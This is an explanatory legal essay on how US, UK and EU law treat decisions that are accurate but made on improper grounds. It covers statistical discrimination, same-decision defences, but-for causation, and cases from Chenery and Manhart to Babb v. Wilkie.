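# Right Result, Wrong Reasons: How Discrimination Law, Administrative Law and Credit Rules Treat Accurate Decisions Made on Improper Grounds

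## How a decision can be right and its reasons wrong

Several branches of law judge a decision by its reasons as well as its result. Anti-discrimination law forbids employers, landlords and lenders to decide on grounds such as race and sex. Administrative law, which governs public bodies, requires officials to weigh the relevant considerations and to have adequate reasons. Credit law requires lenders to explain their refusals. Under any of these, a decision can be accurate, or one the decider was free to make, and still be unlawful because of how the decider reached it. In some areas a good result is then a complete defence, while in others it makes no difference or only reduces what the injured person can recover.

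Suppose a loan officer at a US bank refuses a woman a car loan because she is a woman, without opening her file. The refusal is unlawful even if she would have stopped paying within a year and it saved the bank money. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to deal with refusals like this. The original text, quoted in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), made it unlawful to discriminate "on the basis of sex or marital status" in any aspect of a credit transaction. Congress added race, age and other grounds two years later. The Bureau now writes the detailed rules under the Act, and the general ban in its *§ 1002.4 General rules* has no exception for applicants who would not have repaid. Unequal treatment breaks the rule whether or not the bank consciously intended to discriminate.

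Sex is a *protected characteristic*, a trait that a statute or constitution restricts as a basis for decisions. The bank has also relied on an *improper ground*, a factor or line of reasoning that the law does not allow as a basis for a decision, whatever the result. Improper grounds include much more than protected characteristics. For example, a licensing official relies on one if he rejects a bar's application because he is feuding with the owner.

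### Three meanings of "right"

The bank might say that its refusal was right because this applicant would have defaulted. This claim about one person is usually impossible to check, because an applicant who was refused has no loan to default on.

A lender might say instead that the refusal was accurate on average, meaning that it fits a generalisation that holds for a group. This is a much weaker claim about any one applicant than it sounds. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 8 in every 100 applicants with short credit histories default, against 4 in every 100 of the rest. A lender that refuses everyone with a short history is acting on a true statistic, and a strong one, since the risk is double. It also turns away 92 people who would have repaid for every 8 who would not. An approval can likewise be accurate on average but wrong for the individual, as when somebody with an excellent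 record, whom any sensible model would approve, goes on to default.

Or the bank might say that it was entitled to refuse. Many decisions have no single correct answer, so one bank can turn down a borderline applicant and another accept her without either making a mistake. Public bodies often have this freedom too, and judges are supposed to respect it. The US Supreme Court gave the standard statement of this rule in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1943), a dispute over how the Securities and Exchange Commission had handled a company's reorganisation. It said that where Congress has left a matter to an agency's judgment, a court may not set the decision aside merely because it would have decided differently. "Right" here means only that the decision was one the decider could lawfully have made.

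People switch between these meanings when they defend a decision. A lender that produces default statistics has shown that its decisions are accurate on average, but not that it was right about the woman it refused. If an agency defends a decision by pointing to its discretion, it has not shown that the decision was accurate in any sense.

### Four things that can be wrong with the reasons

The decider may have used a forbidden factor, as the bank did, or an irrelevant one, like the official's feud, that no statute singles out but that has no proper bearing on the matter. The decider may also have given a false reason, a reason too illogical to support the decision, or no reason at all.

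Any of these can accompany a result that is right in any of the three senses. For example, a woman applying for a car loan owes so much that people in her position default at three times the usual rate. She would have defaulted herself, and the bank's policy leaves its officers free to accept or refuse files like hers. A refusal is therefore true of her, accurate on average and within the permitted range, whatever reasons the officer has or gives. He might refuse because she is a woman, or because she once quarrelled with his brother. He might refuse because of her debts but falsely tell her that the branch has stopped making car loans. Or he might write "steady job, no missed payments, refuse", or write nothing.

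The officer who lies about the branch is an unusual case because his real reason was acceptable and only his account of it was false. Lawyers call a stated reason that is not the real reason a *pretext*, and a pretext can hide a reason that is unlawful or merely awkward. The lending rules address the unlawful kind. Under the CFPB's general ban, a lender that treats applicants differently on a prohibited basis is not excused by a stated reason that is a pretext for discrimination.

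Which defects matter depends heavily on who is deciding. The ban on credit discrimination covers only a list of grounds, so a private bank that refuses a loan because of a quarrel with the loan officer's brother has acted foolishly but has not discriminated under the Act. A public authority has less freedom. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 9 Guidance on answering the critical questions*, a companion to an administrative law textbook, lists traditional grounds on which English judges set aside official decisions. They include taking an irrelevant consideration into account, failing to give adequate or intelligible reasons, and deciding on no evidence. The same guidance warns against stretching the list. Many factual mistakes fall outside these grounds, so an official can get a fact wrong and still make a lawful decision.

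### Discrimination by reason and discrimination by effect

American discrimination law contains two separate prohibitions, and accuracy plays a different part in each.

*Disparate treatment*, which UK and EU lawyers call direct discrimination, means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) explains that the US Constitution's Equal Protection Clause and all the civil rights statutes forbid it. The easy cases involve open discrimination, such as a rule that no women may apply. The harder ones involve a requirement that looks neutral, such as a written test, but that the employer adopted to keep a group out. A court then has to decide whether the employer chose the test because of its effect on that group or in spite of it.

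Disparate treatment does not require a hostile motive. Kleinberg and colleagues see plain disparate treatment when an employer prefers men himself, when he gives in to colleagues or customers who do, and when he has no preference but relies on figures showing that women leave the workforce more often than men. Even if the figures are convincing, he may not penalise women because of them, since accuracy on average does not justify a decision openly based on sex.

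A neutral rule has a *disparate impact* when it disproportionately harms a protected group. UK and EU lawyers call this indirect discrimination, and some statutes make it unlawful unless the decider can justify the rule. Suppose a police chief requires recruits to run at a certain speed, and many more women than men fail. The rule does not mention sex, and the chief may never have thought about it. The department must still show a strong connection between running speed and police work, which US law calls business necessity. Its main defence is evidence that the test picks out people who can do the job. The same kind of evidence would not help an employer who had refused to hire women.

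Kleinberg and colleagues set out two competing accounts of what the ban on disparate impact is for. On the first, it is a way of catching hidden motives. Courts cannot read an employer's mind, so they ask whether he has a good neutral justification, and if he has none they suspect an improper motive. On this view, the whole of discrimination law is ultimately about reasons. On the second account, motive is irrelevant, and the aim is to stop practices that keep traditionally subordinated groups down without strong justification. A decision-maker with entirely proper reasons can then still do what the law is meant to prevent.

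Not every law has both prohibitions. The Equal Protection Clause prohibits only disparate treatment. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the statutes on employment discrimination, age discrimination at work and housing, but has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them. For almost fifty years regulators assumed in their rules that it did, relying on committee reports from 1975 and 1976 in which Congress pointed to the employment cases as a guide. In April 2026 the CFPB rejected that view, arguing that the Act lacks the language about effects found in other statutes. Its new rule took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). A lawsuit now challenges the rule, as Rouzer (2026) describes in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The dispute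 doesn't help the bank in the opening example, because that bank committed disparate treatment.

### Judicial review and remand

The usual way to challenge a public body's reasoning is *judicial review*, in which a judge examines whether the body's decision was lawful. For England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review* describes it as a challenge to how a body made its decision. The judge does not ask whether the conclusion was right or replace it with one the court thinks better. Someone who simply believes the official reached the wrong conclusion would need a right of appeal instead.

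A successful challenger may therefore win less than expected. Courts typically *remand* a badly reasoned decision, which means they send it back to the body that made it to decide again. The body may then reach the same conclusion, provided it does so lawfully. In the *Chenery* litigation, the Supreme Court found in 1943 that the Commission's stated grounds could not support its order, and the case went back. When the case returned in 1947, the Court recorded that the Commission had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", so the company's managers were no better off for having won in 1943.

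### How appeal courts treat a wrong reason

Appeal courts are more lenient with lower courts. They normally affirm a correct result even if the lower court "relied upon a wrong ground or gave a wrong reason". The words come from *Helvering v. Gowran*, an earlier tax case, and the Supreme Court restated them in *Chenery* as a settled rule with an obvious justification. If the appeal court knows that the result is correct and knows the proper ground for it, sending the case back only for the lower court to reinstate its decision would waste everybody's time.

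Under this rule, a court can uphold a result on an argument that nobody made earlier. In 1940 the Supreme Court heard a case about a mining company that had tried to choose a particular basis for computing its taxable income. The statute required taxpayers to make that choice in their first return, but the company had made it in an amended return, filed after the deadline. In the courts below, the government had objected only that the return was an amended one, so the company argued that it was too late to raise the missed deadline. The Supreme Court replied that, even if the government's earlier objection had not covered the deadline, a correct decision must stand though the lower tribunal gave the wrong reason for it.

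Judges have occasionally shown the same leniency to people who are not judges. In *John D. Lawton v. Jeremiah J. Dacey, Warden*, a 1965 federal appeals case, a police officer had made an arrest relying on a statute that the prisoner said was unconstitutional. The officer also knew facts that gave him probable cause without the statute. The court thought those facts were enough, whatever the officer's actual reasoning, and remarked that an officer on the beat can hardly be expected to make such precise legal distinctions. It said that if appeal courts forgive trial judges for a wrong reason, an arresting officer deserves at least as much leniency.

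The rule lets a party defend a judgment on new grounds, but a party that wants to change the judgment in its own favour has to bring its own appeal. In *Helvering v. Pfeiffer* (1937), the tax authorities argued before the Supreme Court that a payment of $200,000 should have counted as taxable income. The Court refused to consider the argument because the tax board had decided that the payment was not taxable income, and the authorities had never sought review of that ruling.

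The rule's other limit is that an appeal court cannot uphold a decision if its correctness depends on a fact that only a jury could find and that no jury has found. The court can correct the reasons for a decision on a question of law because such questions have, at least officially, one right answer, and the court has the authority to give it. It cannot supply the reasons when the choice belongs to somebody else. *Chenery* applied the same principle to government agencies, so a court may uphold an agency's discretionary decision only on the reasons the agency gave when it acted.

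### Liability, remedy and proof

The bank would like to borrow the appeal courts' rule that a correct result stands even if it was reached on the wrong ground. The nearest real case is the Supreme Court's *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Co* (1995). Christine McKennon had worked for the newspaper company for some 30 years when it dismissed her at the age of 62. The company said it was cutting costs, and she sued for age discrimination. During the lawsuit she admitted that in her last year she had copied confidential financial documents and taken them home, as "insurance" in case the company tried to push her out because of her age. The company then conceded, for the sake of argument, that it had discriminated against her, but said this no longer mattered because it would have fired her immediately had it known about the copying. Two lower courts agreed and denied her any remedy.

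A unanimous Supreme Court reversed. Its opinion separates three questions that apply to every doctrine in this field: whether there is liability, what remedy follows, and who must prove what.

The lawful reason came too late to affect liability. The company "could not have been motivated by knowledge it did not have", so age remained the only reason for the dismissal, which was still unlawful. But the documents greatly affected the remedy. The Court thought it pointless to order a company to take back someone it could lawfully fire the next day, and it ruled out both reinstatement and pay for future earnings as a general rule in such cases. It left open the possibility of back pay for the period already gone. It also required the employer to prove that the misconduct was so serious that it would in fact have dismissed her for that alone.

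That last requirement is harder for the bank to meet than it may seem. Evidence that the applicant would have defaulted shows that the bank was right to refuse her, but not that it would have refused her if she had been a man. An employer in the newspaper's position has to prove what it would actually have done. If a court held the bank to the same standard, the bank would need its lending criteria, her file as it was on the day of the decision, and its record with men who had similar files.

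## Accurate generalisations about protected groups

Suppose the bank's records showed that women default on car loans more often than men. An officer who refused a woman a loan because of those records would be practising *statistical discrimination*, which means treating an individual according to a generalisation about a group, even a true one. Donohue (2005), in *The Law and Economics of Antidiscrimination Law*, distinguishes this from discrimination out of dislike because the statistical discriminator uses the trait to pursue a legitimate goal, such as making fewer bad loans.

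An American court would still rule against him, for reasons that come mostly from a series of Supreme Court cases in which a party used statistics to defend unequal treatment.

### Beer and pensions

Oklahoma used to let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the state defended the rule before the U.S. Supreme Court as a traffic safety measure. Its best evidence was that police had arrested 2 per cent of men aged 18 to 20 for driving under the influence, about eleven times the rate for women of the same age (0.18 per cent).

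The Court struck the rule down. A law that distinguishes between the sexes must serve an important objective and be substantially related to achieving it, and the Court thought a 2 per cent correlation between being male and driving drunk was far too weak to meet that test. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result, objected that the state was restraining every young man because about 2 per cent of them had probably broken the drinking laws.

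Justice Rehnquist made a fair point in dissent. If Oklahoma had banned beer sales to everyone aged 18 to 20, only about 1 per cent of the people affected would have been arrested drivers. That ban would have fitted the problem even less closely, yet nobody could have called it sex discrimination. Rehnquist thought the Court should ask whether young men posed a sufficiently greater risk than young women to justify different treatment, and he believed they clearly did.

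*Craig* is also a less clear precedent than its reputation suggests, because the majority spent pages criticising the figures. It suspected that police arrested drunk young men but escorted drunk young women home. A roadside survey had found a much smaller gap between the sexes, with 16.5 per cent of male drivers under 20 having drunk in the previous two hours, against 11.4 per cent of female drivers. The majority added that its earlier cases had rejected sex as a criterion even where it was a much better predictor than in this case, so a state with better figures could still have lost. It also objected that Oklahoma's reasoning would let a state guided by statistics alone favour Jews and Italian Catholics over all other Americans, because studies regularly found that they had the lowest rates of problem drinking.

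Two years later, in *Los Angeles Department of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court decided a case in which nobody disputed the statistics. The Department had calculated that its 2,000 female employees would, on average, live a few years longer than its 10,000 male employees and so draw more pension. It therefore made the women pay 14.84 per cent more than the men into the pension fund each month. The Court accepted that women as a class live longer, but held that the Department had broken the law.

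The law in question, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, is the main federal ban on employment discrimination and forbids discrimination against "any individual" because of sex. Many of the Department's women would die sooner than the average man, so they had taken home less pay throughout their careers and would get nothing in return. The Department said it had charged for longevity, not sex, but sex was the only factor affecting lifespan that it had considered.

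The employer's better argument was that equal contributions would be unfair to men, who would be subsidising women's longer retirements. The Court replied that insurance works this way, with healthy members of a scheme paying for the sick and unmarried workers paying towards the pensions of married ones. Congress had decided that sex was not an acceptable way of sorting people, and it had not given employers a defence based on cost.

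Chief Justice Burger found this unrealistic. An employer who thinks women are too weak for heavy labour can test each woman who applies, and she can prove him wrong, but no woman can prove at 40 that she will die at 70. Burger thought employers should be free to use reliable group statistics where individual assessment is impossible.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983) concerned unequal pension benefits rather than the unequal contributions in *Manhart*. Nathalie Norris, an Arizona state employee, was putting $199.50 of her salary each month into a retirement plan. Men and women paid in on the same terms, but every insurance company in the plan paid women a smaller monthly income for life because women live longer on average, the same statistic used in *Manhart*. Arizona argued that it had treated the sexes equally because the two pensions had roughly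 the same actuarial value, which an insurer calculates by multiplying each promised payment by the probability that the retiree will be alive to collect it.

In an invented example that ignores interest, men live on average for 17 years after retiring and women for 20, and a man and a woman have each saved $204,000. His savings buy $1,000 a month and hers buy $850, so on average each gets back the amount saved. But a woman who dies after 17 years has collected only $173,400. The Court saw that Arizona's argument was circular, because the two pensions are equal in value only if the insurer has already used sex to predict how long each person will live, which *Manhart* had ruled out. The insurers' tables left out smoking, drinking, weight and medical history.

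The women in both cases won on liability but obtained only limited relief. In *Manhart* the Court refused to order refunds, partly because pension managers could reasonably have thought the practice lawful and partly because repayment could have devastated pension funds. Justice Marshall objected that the women had earned this money and then had it taken from them. In *Norris* the Court required equal treatment only for benefits earned from later contributions.

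### A military college, a death sentence and a lost job

*Statistical Discrimination* (Starr, 2023) groups these with later cases that concerned more than money. In *United States v. Virginia* (1996), the state defended the exclusion of women from the Virginia Military Institute with expert evidence that the college's harsh "adversative" training did not suit most women. The Court was willing to assume that most women would not choose it, but held that the state had no good reason to exclude the women who wanted to attend and were capable of it.

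In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the jury in a death penalty case had to consider whether the defendant, Buck, would be dangerous in future. An expert called by Buck's own lawyer testified that Buck was probably not dangerous, but that being Black raised the statistical risk, citing racial disparities in arrest and imprisonment. The Court held that the lawyer had made a serious and prejudicial mistake. The ruling was about incompetent defence work, but the Court also said that it would be "patently unconstitutional" for a prosecutor to argue that race made a defendant dangerous. It thought the expert's statistics made matters worse because they gave scientific authority to an old stereotype of Black men as violent.

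*Bearden v. Georgia* (1983) applied similar reasoning to poverty. Georgia had revoked the probation of a man who lost his job and could not keep up the payments he owed. The state cited several studies linking poverty to reoffending, which the Court did not dispute. The Court held that a state cannot justify imprisoning someone who has made genuine efforts to pay by "lumping him together with other poor persons" and calling him dangerous.

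### Starr's rule and its exceptions

Starr calls the principle behind these cases the "prohibition of statistical discrimination". Under this principle, a generalisation about a group cannot justify unequal treatment that would otherwise be illegal, even when the evidence supports the generalisation. The phrase is Starr's, not the Court's. Aziz Huq, another legal scholar, has called the federal courts' approach "hesitant and equivocal". Starr replies that the Supreme Court has been clear and that other courts have failed to follow it.

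The rule has limits, because the U.S. Supreme Court has sometimes accepted generalisations about physical differences connected with childbearing. In *Michael M. v. Superior Court* (1981), it upheld a California law that punished only men for sex with an underage partner. The justices in the majority treated the law as a way to prevent teenage pregnancy by giving men an additional deterrent. The exception is narrower in employment. In 1991 the Court refused to let a company bar women from jobs involving lead exposure, which can harm a foetus.

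Employers have a separate defence when a trait is a genuine occupational qualification, meaning roughly that the job cannot be done without it. Title VII allows this defence for sex in limited circumstances, but never for race. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act has a similar defence, which the Supreme Court has described as extremely narrow.

The rule's largest limit is that it applies only to traits that the law already protects strongly. Universities select students by their school grades, which predict later performance imperfectly, and nobody thinks this raises a constitutional problem. Legislatures set driving and pension ages on broad generalisations about maturity and health, and courts require only a rational basis for them. In these cases, statistics can help justify the law. Starr points out that a drinking ban that applied only to people in their fifties would probably fail,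 because no plausible generalisation supports it. Employment law is much stricter about age than the Constitution is, and credit law has its own rule on age. Poverty gets almost no protection outside criminal justice, so *Bearden* does not help a poor person whom a bank turns away.

### The NFL concussion settlement

Open statistical discrimination by race has not disappeared, despite how firm the doctrine is. In 2015 a federal judge approved a settlement between the National Football League and more than 20,000 former players over brain injuries. To qualify for a payment for cognitive decline, a player took a set of tests, and many examiners "race-normed" the scores, comparing each man with the average for his own racial group. Because Black averages on these tests were lower, a score that counted as impaired for a white player could count as normal for a Black player, who needed a worse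 injury to get the same money.

This adjustment appeared in a confidential manual for doctors but not in the public terms of the settlement. The League defended it on grounds of accuracy. It argued that the tests were supposed to show how far a player had declined, and since nobody had measured him before he was injured, the racial average gave an estimate of where he had started. When some doctors declined to make the adjustment, the League appealed against the resulting awards.

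Two players, Najeh Davenport and Kevin Henry, sued in August 2020. The judge dismissed their case on procedural grounds but sent the settlement's parties to mediation. The League promised in June 2021 to end race-norming, and by August 2022 the administrator had announced payments for a first group of 61 players whose claims had previously failed. No court decided whether the practice was lawful. Starr thinks it clearly was not, because a federal statute bans racial discrimination in contracts, the players' race had plainly affected what they received, and the League's only defence was a generalisation about race and intelligence.

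Thirty years earlier, in 1991, Congress had banned race-norming in employment tests, where it had worked the other way. The Department of Labor had been adjusting the reported results of a job aptitude test by race so that employers could use it without screening out minority applicants.

Courts themselves use tables that sort people by race and sex. When someone is killed or injured, an expert estimates what the victim would have earned, usually from averages for people of the same race and sex. In *United States v. Bedonie* (2004), a case about compensation for two killings, one victim was a Native American baby girl. The expert's figures for her were 44 to 55 per cent of those from a calculation that ignored race and sex. The judge had to ask for the neutral calculation himself. The expert had done thousands of these analyses and said nobody had ever requested one before. A few trial judges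 have refused to use the tables, but Starr found no appeal court that had held the practice unconstitutional, which seems to be partly because lawyers rarely object.

### British and European law

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, took the same position as *Manhart* in the leading British case, *Roma Rights* (2004). In 2001 the UK stationed immigration officers at Prague Airport to turn back passengers who were likely to claim asylum on arrival. Most Czech asylum seekers were Roma, and the officers questioned Roma travellers more suspiciously than others. The court held that this was direct race discrimination. Lady Hale accepted that the officers' suspicion might have had a sound statistical basis, but the law required them to treat each traveller as an individual and not to assume that he shared the group's characteristics, whether or not most of the group did. UK law is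 less strict about age, where a decision-maker can sometimes justify direct discrimination.

The EU went further than the United States on insurance. A 2004 directive told insurers to stop using sex to set premiums and benefits, but let member states keep an exemption where accurate data showed that sex was a decisive factor in the risk. A Belgian consumer group, Test-Achats, challenged the exemption, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down with effect from December 2012. The Court reasoned that EU legislators had chosen equal premiums as their goal and could not then allow an exemption with no end date. It did not hold that every use of accurate statistics about sex is unlawful. After the ruling, young women lost their cheaper car insurance. *Manhart* and *Norris*, by contrast, bind employers. In *Manhart*, the Supreme Court expressly left a retiree free to take an equal lump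 sum to an outside insurer, and Burger pointed out that this insurer could keep using sex-based tables.

### Must people be treated as individuals?

Judges on both sides of the Atlantic rely on much the same argument, which goes like this:

1. The ban on disparate treatment protects each person, and not only the group on average.
2. A true statement about a group leaves open whether a particular member fits it.
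3. A decider who acts on the statement treats a member who does not fit it worse than an outsider who is the same in every other way.
4. The only difference between those two people is the protected characteristic, so the decider has treated one of them worse because of it, and the truth of the statement changes nothing.

The wording of Title VII supports the starting point, and the step about group members is simple arithmetic. But the argument shows a wrong only to the women who will die early, whom the pension table misdescribes, and the courts have gone further. In *Manhart* the Court said that the Department had discriminated against every individual woman it employed, including those who would live to 95. The law also protects the loan applicant who really would have defaulted, although the generalisation is true of her. The objection therefore has to be that nobody should be sorted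 by sex in the first place, even when the generalisation is true of them, and this needs its own justification.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer pressed this difficulty in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, arguing that all judgment generalises. An interview or an aptitude test predicts how someone will perform from how other people with similar answers performed, even though it looks like individual attention. A bank that reads an applicant's whole file uses more generalisations, and finer ones, but it still relies on what happened to earlier borrowers with similar files. If this is right, "treat people as individuals" cannot explain why a university may use grades but a pension fund may not use sex. Ignoring real differences also has drawbacks, and in a line that Donohue quotes, Schauer describes equal treatment as a principle that "comes at a price".

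As a point about reasoning, this is hard to answer. Schauer still accepts some limits, however. By Starr's account, the book defends profiling outside the contexts of race, gender and sexual orientation, and Starr accepts many of its examples. The two disagree mainly about emphasis. Schauer worries that society is too hostile to generalisations, while Starr worries that it tolerates too many of the harmful ones. That leaves open why a few traits should be off limits when most are not.

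One reply is about *subordination*, meaning the way some groups have been kept beneath others. Centuries of unequal treatment have left gaps between groups in income, arrests, health and much else, and any of these gaps could become a statistical excuse. An employer could cite maternity leave, a police officer arrest rates, a lender default rates. Starr argues that if courts accepted these excuses, very little would be left of the ban on disparate treatment, and that people acting from plain hostility would use them too. This reply explains *Buck* very well but fits *Craig* less well, because the rule struck down there disadvantaged young men. Rehnquist noted that young men had no history of mistreatment to point to, and dismissed the argument that all distinctions between the sexes end up hurting women by reinforcing old ideas about their roles.

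Another reply is that acting on a true generalisation can compound a past injustice, a phrase associated with the philosopher Deborah Hellman. In *Bedonie*, discrimination had helped to depress the earnings of Native American women, and the expert used tables of those earnings to calculate a lower figure for a baby's lost future earnings. Starr adds that such low awards project the disparities of earlier generations onto later ones. This reply cannot easily account for *Manhart*, though, because no comparable injustice obviously explains women's longer lives. It also applies beyond disparate treatment, because neutral factors such as income can carry the effects of past wrongs just as well.

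The third reply concerns traits that people cannot change. Stevens objected in *Craig* that Oklahoma's rule depended on "an accident of birth", and cited an earlier opinion saying that legal burdens should bear some relation to individual responsibility. A young man can do nothing about being male, whereas a student can work for better grades. This reply is appealing but does not match the list of protected characteristics. The law protects religion even though people can change it, and employers routinely reward natural talents that people cannot change. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) treats immutability as only one of several things that make a trait worth protecting, alongside its relevance to the decision, a history of oppression and its importance to social identity.

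Schauer's concern for accuracy can also support the opposite conclusion, because people are bad at telling true generalisations from stereotypes, especially about race and sex, and allowing the true ones will let in many false ones. Starr's examples include lost-earnings estimates built on badly outdated data, and racial adjustments to kidney tests that specialists have since abandoned on medical grounds. This is a good reason for a general rule against such generalisations, since courts cannot audit every statistic. But the argument would not have helped the women in *Manhart*, because their employer's figures were correct.

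None of these replies covers every case, and the law's list of protected traits probably reflects all of them to some degree. A person harmed by a crude generalisation may therefore have no claim. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) reports that Dutch insurers charged some drivers more because their apartment numbers included a letter, such as 4A. A careful driver at 4A has much the same complaint as a careful young man in Oklahoma, but an apartment number is not a protected characteristic.

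## When the forbidden factor would not have changed the result

In the pension cases, sex was the only difference between the people who paid more and those who paid less. In most disputes, the decider had a lawful reason as well as an unlawful one, and insists that it would have made the same decision without the unlawful one. American lawyers call these *mixed-motive* cases.

In an invented example, an employer marks job candidates out of 100, takes off 5 points for a forbidden factor, and hires everyone who finishes with 60 or more. The deduction takes Ana from 63 to 58 and Beth from 50 to 45. The employer has treated both women unfairly in the same way, but the deduction is a *but-for cause* of Ana's rejection only. A but-for cause is a factor without which the decision would have been different, and Beth would have been rejected anyway. It need not be the only cause, since Ana would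 also have got the job if she had earned 65.

### A teacher's phone call

The *same-decision defence* requires the decider to prove that the result would have been the same without the improper ground. Its leading statement is the Supreme Court's decision in *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). Doyle, an Ohio schoolteacher without tenure, had argued with cafeteria staff over how much spaghetti they served him, sworn about students and made an obscene gesture at two girls. He then called a local radio station and told it about his principal's memo on how teachers should dress. The school board declined to renew his contract and gave him a letter citing the gesture and the call.

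The board could have let Doyle go for no reason at all, but not for exercising his right to free speech. The lower courts found that the Constitution protected the call. Because the call had played a "substantial part" in the board's decision, they ordered the board to reinstate him.

The Supreme Court unanimously thought this went too far and set out a two-step test. The employee must first show that protected conduct was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The employer can then defeat the claim by proving that it would, more likely than not, have reached the same decision without that conduct. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a teacher with a poor record could end up better off for having made a protected phone call than if he had never made it. When the case went back, the board proved that it would have made the same decision anyway, and Doyle lost.

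If a public employer took the 5 points off for protected speech, Ana would win under this test and Beth would lose.

### *Price Waterhouse* and the 1991 amendment

In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to sex discrimination. Ann Hopkins was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership at an accounting firm, which put her candidacy on hold. She had helped to win a $25 million government contract, and the trial judge found that no other candidate that year had a comparable record of winning major contracts. He also found that staff complaints about her harshness were genuine. But one partner had called her "macho", another had recommended "a course at charm school", and the man who explained the firm's decision to her advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely.

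The firm argued that it had broken the law only if Hopkins's sex was decisive, and that she had to prove this. Hopkins argued that the firm broke the law as soon as it let her sex play any part, and that proving it would have made the same decision anyway could only limit what she recovered. Four justices, one short of a majority, concluded that the plaintiff must prove that sex played a motivating part, meaning that an employer truthfully giving its reasons when it made the decision would have mentioned that she was a woman. The employer could then avoid liability by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. Two more justices agreed, for narrower reasons, that the burden should shift to the firm. On remand, the trial judge found that the firm had not met that burden and ordered it to make Hopkins a partner.

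Under this rule Ana wins and Beth gets nothing, not even a ruling that the employer discriminated against her. Congress objected to this result. Justice Ginsburg (2013), in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar*, quotes a House committee's view that those who discriminate must be held liable for their actions. In 1991 Congress amended Title VII to give later plaintiffs roughly the rule Hopkins had asked for.

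Under the current text in *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, published by the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces the statute, a plaintiff establishes a violation by showing that race, colour, religion, sex or national origin was "a motivating factor", even though other factors also motivated the employer. If the employer proves that it would have acted the same way regardless, the court may still declare that the employer broke the law, order it to change its practices, and make it pay the plaintiff's legal costs for that claim. The court may not award damages or back pay, or order the employer to hire, reinstate or promote anyone. The D.C. Circuit (2007), a federal appeals court, described what remains for the employer as a "limited affirmative defense" that restricts remedies without removing liability.

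So Beth now wins her case. She may get a declaration, an order to stop deducting the points, and her lawyer's fees, but she won't get the job or any money for herself.

### The return of but-for causation

Congress made this change only to Title VII. Jack Gross, a 54-year-old manager at an insurance company, lost many of his responsibilities to a woman in her early forties whom he had once supervised. He sued for age discrimination, and the judge told the jury to find for him if age had played a part in the demotion, unless the company proved that it would have demoted him anyway. The jury awarded him $46,945.

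In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services, Inc.* (2009), five Supreme Court justices held that this instruction was wrong. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act forbids an employer to act "because of" age, which they read to require but-for causation. The employee has to prove it, and the burden never shifts to the employer. They noted that Congress had amended both the Act and Title VII in 1991 but had added the "motivating factor" language only to Title VII. Justice Stevens replied in dissent that Title VII also uses the words "because of", and that *Price Waterhouse* had refused to read them as requiring but-for causation. I think he had the stronger argument about precedent, but the majority's rule is the law.

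The same five-to-four split decided the case of Naiel Nassar, a doctor of Middle Eastern descent who accused his supervisor at a Texas medical school of discrimination. According to Ginsburg's dissent, a senior colleague then opposed his move to an affiliated hospital, which withdrew its job offer. The jury found that the school had retaliated and had failed to prove it would have done the same thing without his complaint, and awarded him more than $3.6 million. The Supreme Court set the retaliation verdict aside because Title VII's "motivating factor" rule does not cover retaliation, so Nassar had to prove but-for causation. Ginsburg pointed out that when an employee claims both discrimination and retaliation, the jury must now apply two different tests in one trial.

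The third case, *Comcast Corporation v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (Gorsuch, 2020), concerned section 1981, a federal statute that bans race discrimination in making contracts. A Black-owned television company said that Comcast had refused to carry its channels because of race. Justice Gorsuch wrote the Court's opinion, and all the justices agreed on the result. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the plaintiff must allege but-for causation at the outset and bear the burden of proving it throughout the lawsuit.

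Ana can win under all three rulings, because the score sheet shows that 5 points cost her the job. Beth loses under all three.

### An unfair process with the same result

A court can accept but-for causation and still find for Beth. The forbidden factor her employer used caused her deduction but not her rejection, so the outcome depends on which of the two the law treats as the wrong.

In *Babb v. Wilkie* (2020), a pharmacist at a federal veterans' hospital sued for age discrimination under a provision that applies only to federal employers and requires them to make personnel decisions "free from any discrimination based on age". The Supreme Court held that a decision is not free from discrimination if age affected how the employer reached it, even if the result would have been the same. Justice Alito gave the example of an employer who takes 5 points off the score of every candidate over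 40. But an employee who wants reinstatement or back pay must still prove that age changed the result. Without that proof, she can get only forward-looking relief, such as an order to stop the practice.

The Court had drawn a similar distinction under the Constitution in *Texas v. Lesage* (1999). A white applicant sued the University of Texas for considering race when it rejected him from a doctoral programme. The programme had about 20 places and 223 applicants, 73 of whom had both better grades and better test scores than he did. The Court held that he could not recover damages if the university would have rejected him anyway. Someone challenging a continuing practice, however, can seek an order that lets him compete on equal terms next time, without proving that he would be selected.

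*Comcast* left open a related question about harm done while the parties were still negotiating. The television company said that Comcast had made it perform pointless tasks costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Court sends race-discrimination case back to lower courts* (Howe, 2020) reports that Ginsburg thought Comcast should have to answer for those tasks if race was the reason for them, whatever it would have decided about the channels.

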